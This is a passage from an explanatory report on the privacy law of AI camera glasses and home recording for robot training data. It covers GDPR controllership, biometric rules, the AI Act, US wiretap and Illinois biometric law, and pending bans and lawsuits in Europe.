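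Researchers have good reasons to ask for broad permission. They can't predict every useful experiment, other scientists need the data to check results, and finding hundreds of former participants years later may be impossible. But participants can't weigh up a use that nobody has described to them. A form could offer separate choices for the original study, other academic research, commercial training and publication, so someone could accept the first two and refuse the others.

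Workers should be asked separately about publication because it is hard to reverse. Build AI released its dataset under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and redistribution. The dataset's page shows more than 245,000 downloads in a month, though this probably includes repeated downloads. If a worker asked to withdraw, the company could delete her folder from the page but could not retrieve every copy.

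### Partners, children and cleaners

Paid recording can turn a home into a workplace for everyone in it. The Ahmeds film themselves cooking, watching Netflix and playing table tennis in their one-bedroom flat. Both wear cameras and get paid, so their arrangement is fairly equal. If only one partner earned the $1,200, the other would have to either accept being filmed or cost the household that income.

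A company's instructions also affect how easily other people in the home can avoid being recorded. Instawork gives its recorders in Los Angeles set tasks of two to 15 minutes, so a flatmate could stay out of the kitchen until the dishes were done. Sunain, the company that pays the Ahmeds, encourages people to behave naturally and move between tasks, which may teach robots more about how people live but makes the recording harder to avoid. Parents can decide whether their children are filmed, but a parent paid by the hour has a reason to allow it. Recording while the children are at school would avoid this conflict.

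Cleaners may be recorded at work or may wear the camera themselves. SFLC.in's *The unspoken cost of advancing Physical AI* summarises reports that the Indian home-services start-up Pronto had its workers wear outward-facing cameras while they washed dishes, folded laundry and cooked in customers' homes. According to Outlook Business, customers were alarmed, and the company reportedly admitted to running a pilot to collect AI training data. The Human Rights Research Center points out that Pronto's privacy rules concern the customer and largely leave out the worker wearing the camera. Objecting is also harder for cleaners, who may lose the work, than for customers, who can book another service.

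When a householder wears smart glasses around a cleaner or carer, the worker is the one recorded. The householder may only want help with a recipe, but the video also shows when the cleaner arrived and how long she rested. Telling her about the glasses before she accepts the job would at least let her refuse it before she depends on the income.

Camera glasses could also make it easier for one member of a household to control another. In 2018, Diana Freed and colleagues published a study of technology in abusive relationships, based on accounts from 89 survivors and professionals who work with them. Much of the abuse took little technical skill. Abusers often got into a partner's phone or account through its ordinary user interface, or installed a ready-made spying app.

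A wearable assistant offers similar opportunities. A man who knows the passcode to his partner's phone could read the questions she has asked her glasses, such as one about a solicitor's letter. If he wears the glasses himself, he doesn't need access to any of her devices. With a searchable memory like the one in EgoLife, he could ask who had visited and what they talked about. Such systems still make mistakes, and a wrong answer could just as easily lead to an accusation.

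Nobody seems to have measured how often abusers use camera glasses in this way. In the best-known household case, glasses on a bedside table filmed a woman undressing, according to the lawsuit, which doesn't suggest that her partner meant to record her.

Couples and flatmates can agree to keep camera glasses out of bedrooms and bathrooms, ask guests before recording them, and delete each other's pictures on request. These rules work only if everyone in the home can insist on them. A woman who is afraid of her partner may not dare to, and if she deleted a recording from his phone, an alert to him about the deletion could put her in danger.

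## Which laws apply, and who is responsible

When someone can't safely insist on a household agreement, the law may be the only protection they have left. In the EU, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies when someone processes information about an identifiable person. Collecting a picture counts as processing even if software deletes it a second later.

Under the GDPR, the *controller*, whoever decides why and how personal data is processed, must inform the people concerned and have a legal basis. For camera glasses, that basis is usually consent or a *legitimate interest*, a reason for the processing that outweighs the interests of the person recorded. The *household exemption* excludes purely personal or household activity from the GDPR.

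The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains how it reads these rules in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). Rijo (2026) points out in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* that the statement of 13 October is preliminary and doesn't bind or name any company. But it shows how national regulators are likely to decide cases.

### Four recordings under the GDPR

| Recording | Does the household exemption cover the wearer? | Controller | Legal basis |
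|---|---|---|---|
| Family video sent only to relatives | Yes | Nobody for the filming, but a company that uses the video for its own purposes is one | The wearer needs none |
| Clip on a public account | No | The wearer, and the platform for its own uses | Consent, or sometimes legitimate interest |
| AI query about a stranger | Disputed | The AI provider and, in Hamburg's view, the wearer | Possibly legitimate interest in answering the question |
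| Bystander footage used for training | Disputed | The AI company and, in Hamburg's view, the wearer | Probably none |

**A family video.** If the woman in the kitchen films the cook's daughter blowing out birthday candles and sends the video only to him, the exemption covers her. The EDPB notes that criminal, civil and employment law can still apply. The exemption doesn't cover companies. A company that only stores the video on her instructions is normally a *processor*, which has fewer duties than a controller. If it analyses the video for its own purposes, it is a controller.

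The exemption is less certain when strangers are in view. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not cover a Czech homeowner whose fixed camera continuously filmed the public pavement outside his house. The court also accepted that protecting his family and property could be a legitimate interest, so the camera was not necessarily illegal.

The exemption ends when the wearer posts a clip publicly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had published web pages about her colleagues that mentioned one colleague's foot injury. The Court ruled that the exemption does not cover publication to an indefinite number of people, and that the injury was health data, which has extra protection. A public video of the box of epilepsy tablets with the flatmate's name on it would fall outside the exemption and reveal health data.

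In *Buivids* (2019), a man had filmed police officers in a Latvian police station and posted the video on YouTube. The exemption did not cover him either, but the Court left open whether his video was journalism, for which the law makes exceptions. Someone who posts evidence of police misconduct may therefore have a defence that the influencers who secretly filmed women would find hard to use.

Suppose a woman on a crowded tram asks her smart glasses what is written on a stranger's jacket. According to the EDPB, the AI provider can be a controller when it analyses a picture of other people to answer her. It is less clear whether she is exempt herself, because the EDPB counts personal translation as exempt "in a private context" and a crowded tram is hardly private.

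Consent is unlikely to work here because it has to come before the recording. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the EDPB's view that consent given afterwards "would not be valid". People must also be given the essential facts, such as who is filming and why, when the camera collects their data, according to PPC Land's account of a 2025 Court of Justice ruling on body cameras worn by ticket inspectors on Stockholm's public transport.

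Legitimate interest is more promising for a company that only answers the question. The company could argue that it needs the picture, deletes it at once and learns nothing about the stranger. Redacting faces, as Google plans to do, would strengthen that argument. Hamburg's data protection authority is stricter with wearers. It asks whether they have a genuine interest, whether the recording is necessary, and whose interests weigh more. Because the glasses can record covertly, it expects the bystander's interests to prevail in most everyday situations, unless wearers do more to make people aware of the recording.

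**Training.** If a company reuses the picture to train a model, this new purpose must be compatible with the original one. The EDPB thinks a legitimate interest would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training, because bystanders don't expect it and may not know about the recording. This supports Hamburg's view, described earlier, that Meta generally lacks a legal basis.

### Can a wearer share responsibility with Meta?

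Hamburg's authority also holds wearers responsible. Its reasoning, as PPC Land describes it, has three steps:

1. The wearer decides to switch on the device and point it at a scene, so she is a controller unless the household exemption covers her.
2. If she has not opted out of AI training, the exemption can't apply, because the data leaves her private sphere and serves a company's separate purpose.
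3. She and Meta are then *joint controllers* of the bystander's training data. Both need a legal basis, and neither is likely to have one.

The authority relies partly on *Fashion ID* (2019), a case about a clothing retailer that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The Court of Justice held the retailer jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, even though the retailer could not see the data.

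Wearers could also use that judgment in their defence. The Court did not hold the retailer responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By the same logic, the woman might be responsible for sending Meta a picture of the cook, but not for Meta's training on it. The retailer had also installed the button to promote its products, whereas she may never have opened the menu where Meta lets users object to training.

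Under Hamburg's approach, two guests could film the same birthday party with identical glasses, and only the one who had opted out of training would be exempt. This is odd, though it makes some sense because the setting determines where the video goes. It would be fairer to hold Meta mainly responsible, since it chose the default and a wearer can't remove a bystander's face from a trained model. Joint control would still allow that. The EDPB says companies should not rely on wearers to meet the companies' own duties, such as informing bystanders.

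The German law firm Noerr disagrees with Hamburg about private filming in public. Its *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* argues that the exemption depends on why a recording is made rather than where. Ryneš's camera watched one area continuously, while people film a school play or a holiday occasionally and for personal reasons. Noerr adds that observers can't always tell whether a person holding a phone is reading or filming. It would still exclude voyeuristic recordings, targeted recordings of individuals and indiscriminate filming from the exemption.

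Noerr's reading fits the wording of the exemption, which refers to personal activity and does not mention place. Sweden's regulator takes a similar view, treating the glasses much like phones and considering the GDPR relevant when wearers share recordings widely. But the argument concerns wearers who keep their recordings private. It doesn't give Meta a legal basis for analysing those recordings or training on them.

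Noerr's description of Germany as an outlier, debating bans while its neighbours issue guidance, is out of date. The Dutch data protection authority examined six models of AI camera glasses and on 19 November advised consumers not to buy such glasses for general use for now, according to *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026). Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a coordinated EU position.

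The best precedent for Meta on training is a May 2025 decision by the Higher Regional Court in Cologne. The court refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts because it considered Meta's interest legitimate. Hamburg's authority replies that those users had accounts, had chosen to publish, and could learn about the training and object. None of this applies to a stranger recorded on a tram. The contrast is imperfect because public posts also show people who never signed up, though those pictures are already public.

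Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry association, favours better product design and public information over bans. It distinguishes recording from merely processing sensor data for a function. This distinction is useful because a picture that glasses delete immediately is less risky than one they keep, but the GDPR covers both. In Bitkom's own survey, 43% of Germans aged 16 or over had used smart glasses or wanted to, while 76% did not want other people's glasses to record them.

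### When face, gaze and movement data is biometric

The GDPR defines *biometric data* as data that comes from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural traits and can uniquely identify that person. Article 9 prohibits using it for unique identification unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The same sensor stream can therefore be biometric data in one use and ordinary personal data in another.

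| Data | Use | Does the biometric prohibition apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a face | Keeping it in an album | No |
| Position of a face in a picture | Blurring it | No |
| Face or voice embedding | Finding a match in a gallery | Yes |
| Gaze | Choosing the right jar | No |
| Gaze or iris pattern | Checking who is wearing the headset | Yes |
| Head and hand movements | Drawing an avatar | No |
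| Head and hand movements | Linking two accounts to one person | Yes |

Luxembourg's data protection authority reminds wearers of this prohibition in its advice on smart glasses. Hamburg's authority believes that both Meta and the wearer would have to meet the stricter rules if Meta switched on face recognition.

Consent from the people enrolled in the gallery would probably not be enough. In its guidelines on video devices, the EDPB gives the example of a hotel that uses face recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed, but the system also has to scan every other guest, so the hotel needs those guests' consent too. Glasses that recognise only the wearer's friends would also have to scan strangers, so the strangers' consent would be needed as well.

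Data can also be sensitive without being biometric. If software inferred an illness from hand tremors, the result would be health data, even if it identified nobody. In a June 2026 compendium by the G7 countries' regulators, CNIL notes that separate EU rules on connected devices require the user's consent before anyone stores or reads information on the glasses. The rules exempt what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has asked for. They protect the wearer's gaze and motion data but give bystanders little protection.

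The AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, adds rules about what companies, employers and police may do with such data. Its definition of biometric data is broader than the GDPR's, because the data does not have to make unique identification possible. Several of its bans have applied since February 2025:

- Nobody may build a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. It is less clear whether this covers a company that uses photos already on its own social network.
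- Employers and schools may not use biometric data to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore could not use a headset's gaze data to look for boredom, but fatigue does not count as an emotion under the Act.
- Nobody may use biometric data to sort individuals by inferred sexual orientation, religion or certain other sensitive traits.
- Police may use live face recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances.

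The police rule would not stop a consumer product from naming strangers. Such a product would probably count as a high-risk system, but the duties for those systems do not apply until December 2027. The Act's duties for organisations that use AI do not cover people who use it for purely personal purposes, so most of the responsibility would fall on the manufacturer.

### The EU's plan to change the rules on training

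The EU is considering changes to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training. The Commission proposed giving people an unconditional right to object. On 21 October, the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on a version without that right. As of early December, the changes are not law. The Council and the European Parliament would first have to agree on a final text.

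Soares explains that the Council's version relies on the existing right to object in Article 21. People have to give reasons related to their own situation, and a company may keep using their data if it can show compelling grounds that override those reasons. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that this would reduce people's control and let companies keep training "without obstacles".

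Supporters mainly want clearer rules. According to the IoT M2M Council's *EU EDPB tightens IoT data collection clause*, the Commission hopes to make compliance easier and reduce the number of consent requests. *AI at risk in the EU* compares the EU with the UK, which has broadly the same data protection rules. British regulators decided quickly that Meta could train on its users' public data, while companies in the EU waited months for an opinion that each national authority then had to apply.

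In that opinion, issued at the request of Ireland's regulator, the EDPB (2024) already accepts that legitimate interest can justify AI training in some cases. Writing this into the GDPR would therefore change less than either side suggests. Companies would still have to balance their interests against other people's, and the EDPB gives little weight to commercial innovation alone. The reform would help Meta most with its users' own posts and questions, because it can inform those users and let them object.

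Bystanders can use their right to object only if they know someone has filmed them, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid told Soares. A rule excluding bystanders from training data by default would protect them better than either version of that right.

In October, BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, sent a letter titled *Covert surveillance through “smart” glasses must not become the norm in Europe* to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and other officials, asking for stronger safeguards. In early December, Virkkunen expressed confidence in the existing rules but acknowledged the need for safeguards.

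### Sound and face data in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, so a bystander's rights depend heavily on the state and the type of data. The law often protects sound more than pictures. Under the federal Wiretap Act, someone who takes part in a private conversation can usually record it without telling the others, but about a dozen states require everyone's consent for at least some conversations. In California, people can claim $5,000 for each illegal recording of a confidential conversation, or three times their losses if that is more.

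If the shared kitchen were in California and the woman secretly recorded a confidential talk with the cook, she would probably break state law but not federal law. She takes no part in the phone call in the background, so her consent would not permit her to record it, even under federal law. But both laws require intent, and she only wanted to know what was in the jar. The cook was also using speakerphone in a shared room, which makes it harder to argue that he expected privacy. Eavesdropping laws are therefore hard to apply to incidental recording, even if it happens every day.

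Illinois has the best-known law on biometric data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the iris or retina, and scans of hand or face geometry, but not ordinary photographs. Before collecting such data, a company must explain in writing what it will collect, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent, or $5,000 if intentional or reckless, without proving any harm beyond the violation itself. Since 2024, each person can generally recover only once for repeated scans by the same company using the same method. Scanning 100,000 people illegally could still cost a company between $100 million and $500 million.

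Gaze direction and head movement are not on the list. Hand tracking might be, since the software measures joint positions and sometimes bone lengths, but a company could argue that it tracks gestures rather than identifying hands.

Two rulings may limit what bystanders can claim:

- In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court decided that Apple did not possess or collect face and fingerprint data that stayed on customers' own devices. A company that keeps its gallery on the wearer's phone could use the same argument.
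- In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued because it had scanned his face in friends' photos. A federal appeals court ruled against him because the numbers Facebook computed from non-users' faces could not identify them. Facebook had deleted those numbers after finding no match. Glasses that store unmatched faces to recognise them later, as the code for Name Tag would have done, would be harder to defend.

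In Europe, the hotel in the EDPB's example would need consent from every guest it scans, while the American court found that a scan without a match could fall outside the Illinois law.

Texas has a similar biometric law that only its attorney general can enforce. Meta paid the state $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle a case over Facebook's earlier face recognition.

*歐盟發布智慧眼鏡隱私指引 防堵錄影功能侵害民眾權益* (何, 2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill specifically about smart glasses in late September. The bill would have penalised recording with smart glasses in places such as changing rooms and clinics, but Newsom objected that its definition of a wearable recording device was too broad. The veto leaves in place California's existing ban on secretly filming people undressing, which applies to any camera.

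Ordinary criminal law can also apply. In August, witnesses told Boston police that a man had filmed children at a public spray pool with a phone and camera sunglasses. Police had a case partly because these witnesses noticed him. According to SmarterArticles, he was facing 69 further charges by September and pleaded not guilty.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about privacy. Senators have sent Meta the letters described earlier, but these don't oblige it to change anything. The clearest federal restriction applies to the government's own staff. Nicolaus reports that the immigration agency ICE has banned the glasses after officers wore them on operations. Some courts, including those in Philadelphia, have banned the glasses from their buildings.

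### Bans and complaints elsewhere

The table shows the latest known status of the main cases and proposals outside the United States.

| Place | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Court case to stop sales of Meta's AI glasses | Filed on 26 November, ruling expected by 24 December |
| Germany | Criminal complaint by HateAid | Filed in August, no charges known |
| Germany | Consumer federation's lawsuit against Ray-Ban | Filed on 24 November |
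| Hamburg | Ban on public transport and in swimming pools | Parliament adopted a motion on 2 September, but this is not yet a ban |
| Norway | Temporary ban in certain public places | Government plan as of October |
| Oslo | Ban on recording glasses in schools | Adopted |
| Paris | Criminal investigations into men filming women on the street | Prosecutors announced them in September |
| India | Two legal notices to Meta from the Internet Freedom Foundation | No court precedent on manufacturers' liability as of October |

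HateAid's complaint accuses managers at Meta, Ray-Ban and Oakley, and at four retailers, of selling illegal spying devices. German law bans products that look like everyday objects and are intended to record people unnoticed. According to Notebookcheck, selling one can lead to a fine or up to two years in prison, and the state can confiscate the profits.

In 2017, the Bundesnetzagentur applied this ban to Cayla, an internet-connected doll with a microphone, but it has not applied it to the Ray-Ban Metas because they have a recording light. HateAid argues that people can hardly tell the second-generation Wayfarer from the version without a camera. In a survey that HateAid published, 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light as a recording signal. The survey supports HateAid's argument that the glasses can record people unnoticed, but prosecutors may also have to show that the glasses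 are intended to do so. Meta can point to the light and its measures against tampering as evidence that they are not.

The German consumer federation claims that Ray-Ban's sellers failed to tell buyers that using the glasses in public can break privacy law. This claim is narrower and may be easier to prove. The federation has also started proceedings against Meta over misleading advertising. If the federation wins, buyers would get better warnings, but the glasses would not necessarily come off the market.

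Norway's government wants a temporary ban while experts draft permanent rules.

Japanese courts tend to reject complaints about fixed security cameras that don't target a particular person. CNIL's compendium suggests that glasses with face recognition and location data could be treated differently, because they can follow someone from place to place. Noerr, by contrast, considers a fixed camera more intrusive than a mobile one. Both can be right, since a fixed camera records everyone who passes one spot, even though it can't follow them.

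### What enforcement has achieved

So far, regulators have changed the design of Meta's glasses more than how the data is used. The clearest example is the larger recording light that followed Ireland's criticism of the 2021 model. No data protection authority appears to have fined Meta over the glasses, and no EU court is known to have stopped their sale. In July, Hamburg's commissioner announced that he intended to ban their use in public. He then published a report, but no order appears to have followed.

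The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, so weak penalties are not the main obstacle to enforcement. Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, which gives Ireland's regulator the lead in most cross-border cases against it. Hamburg's data protection authority can publish findings, but it has limited power to act against Meta on its own. Individual wearers are hard to pursue because a bystander would have to notice the recording and find out who made it, and a regulator could not handle thousands of disputes between strangers.

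Pressure from people other than regulators has brought some quicker results. Meta removed the Name Tag code after reports by journalists. According to heise online's *Meta Ray-Bans*, journalists' reports also led the UK's data protection authority to question Meta about its reviewers. In October, the eyewear chain Hans Anders stopped selling the glasses in its Dutch and Belgian shops. In the United States, *Bartone v. Meta* is still undecided.

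The Dutch case could have a much larger effect. The groups behind it want the Amsterdam court to halt sales, require changes to glasses that people already own, and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. If the court granted only the ban on training, people could keep using their glasses, but Meta could not train on recordings of Dutch bystanders, even those who had not noticed a light or filed an objection.
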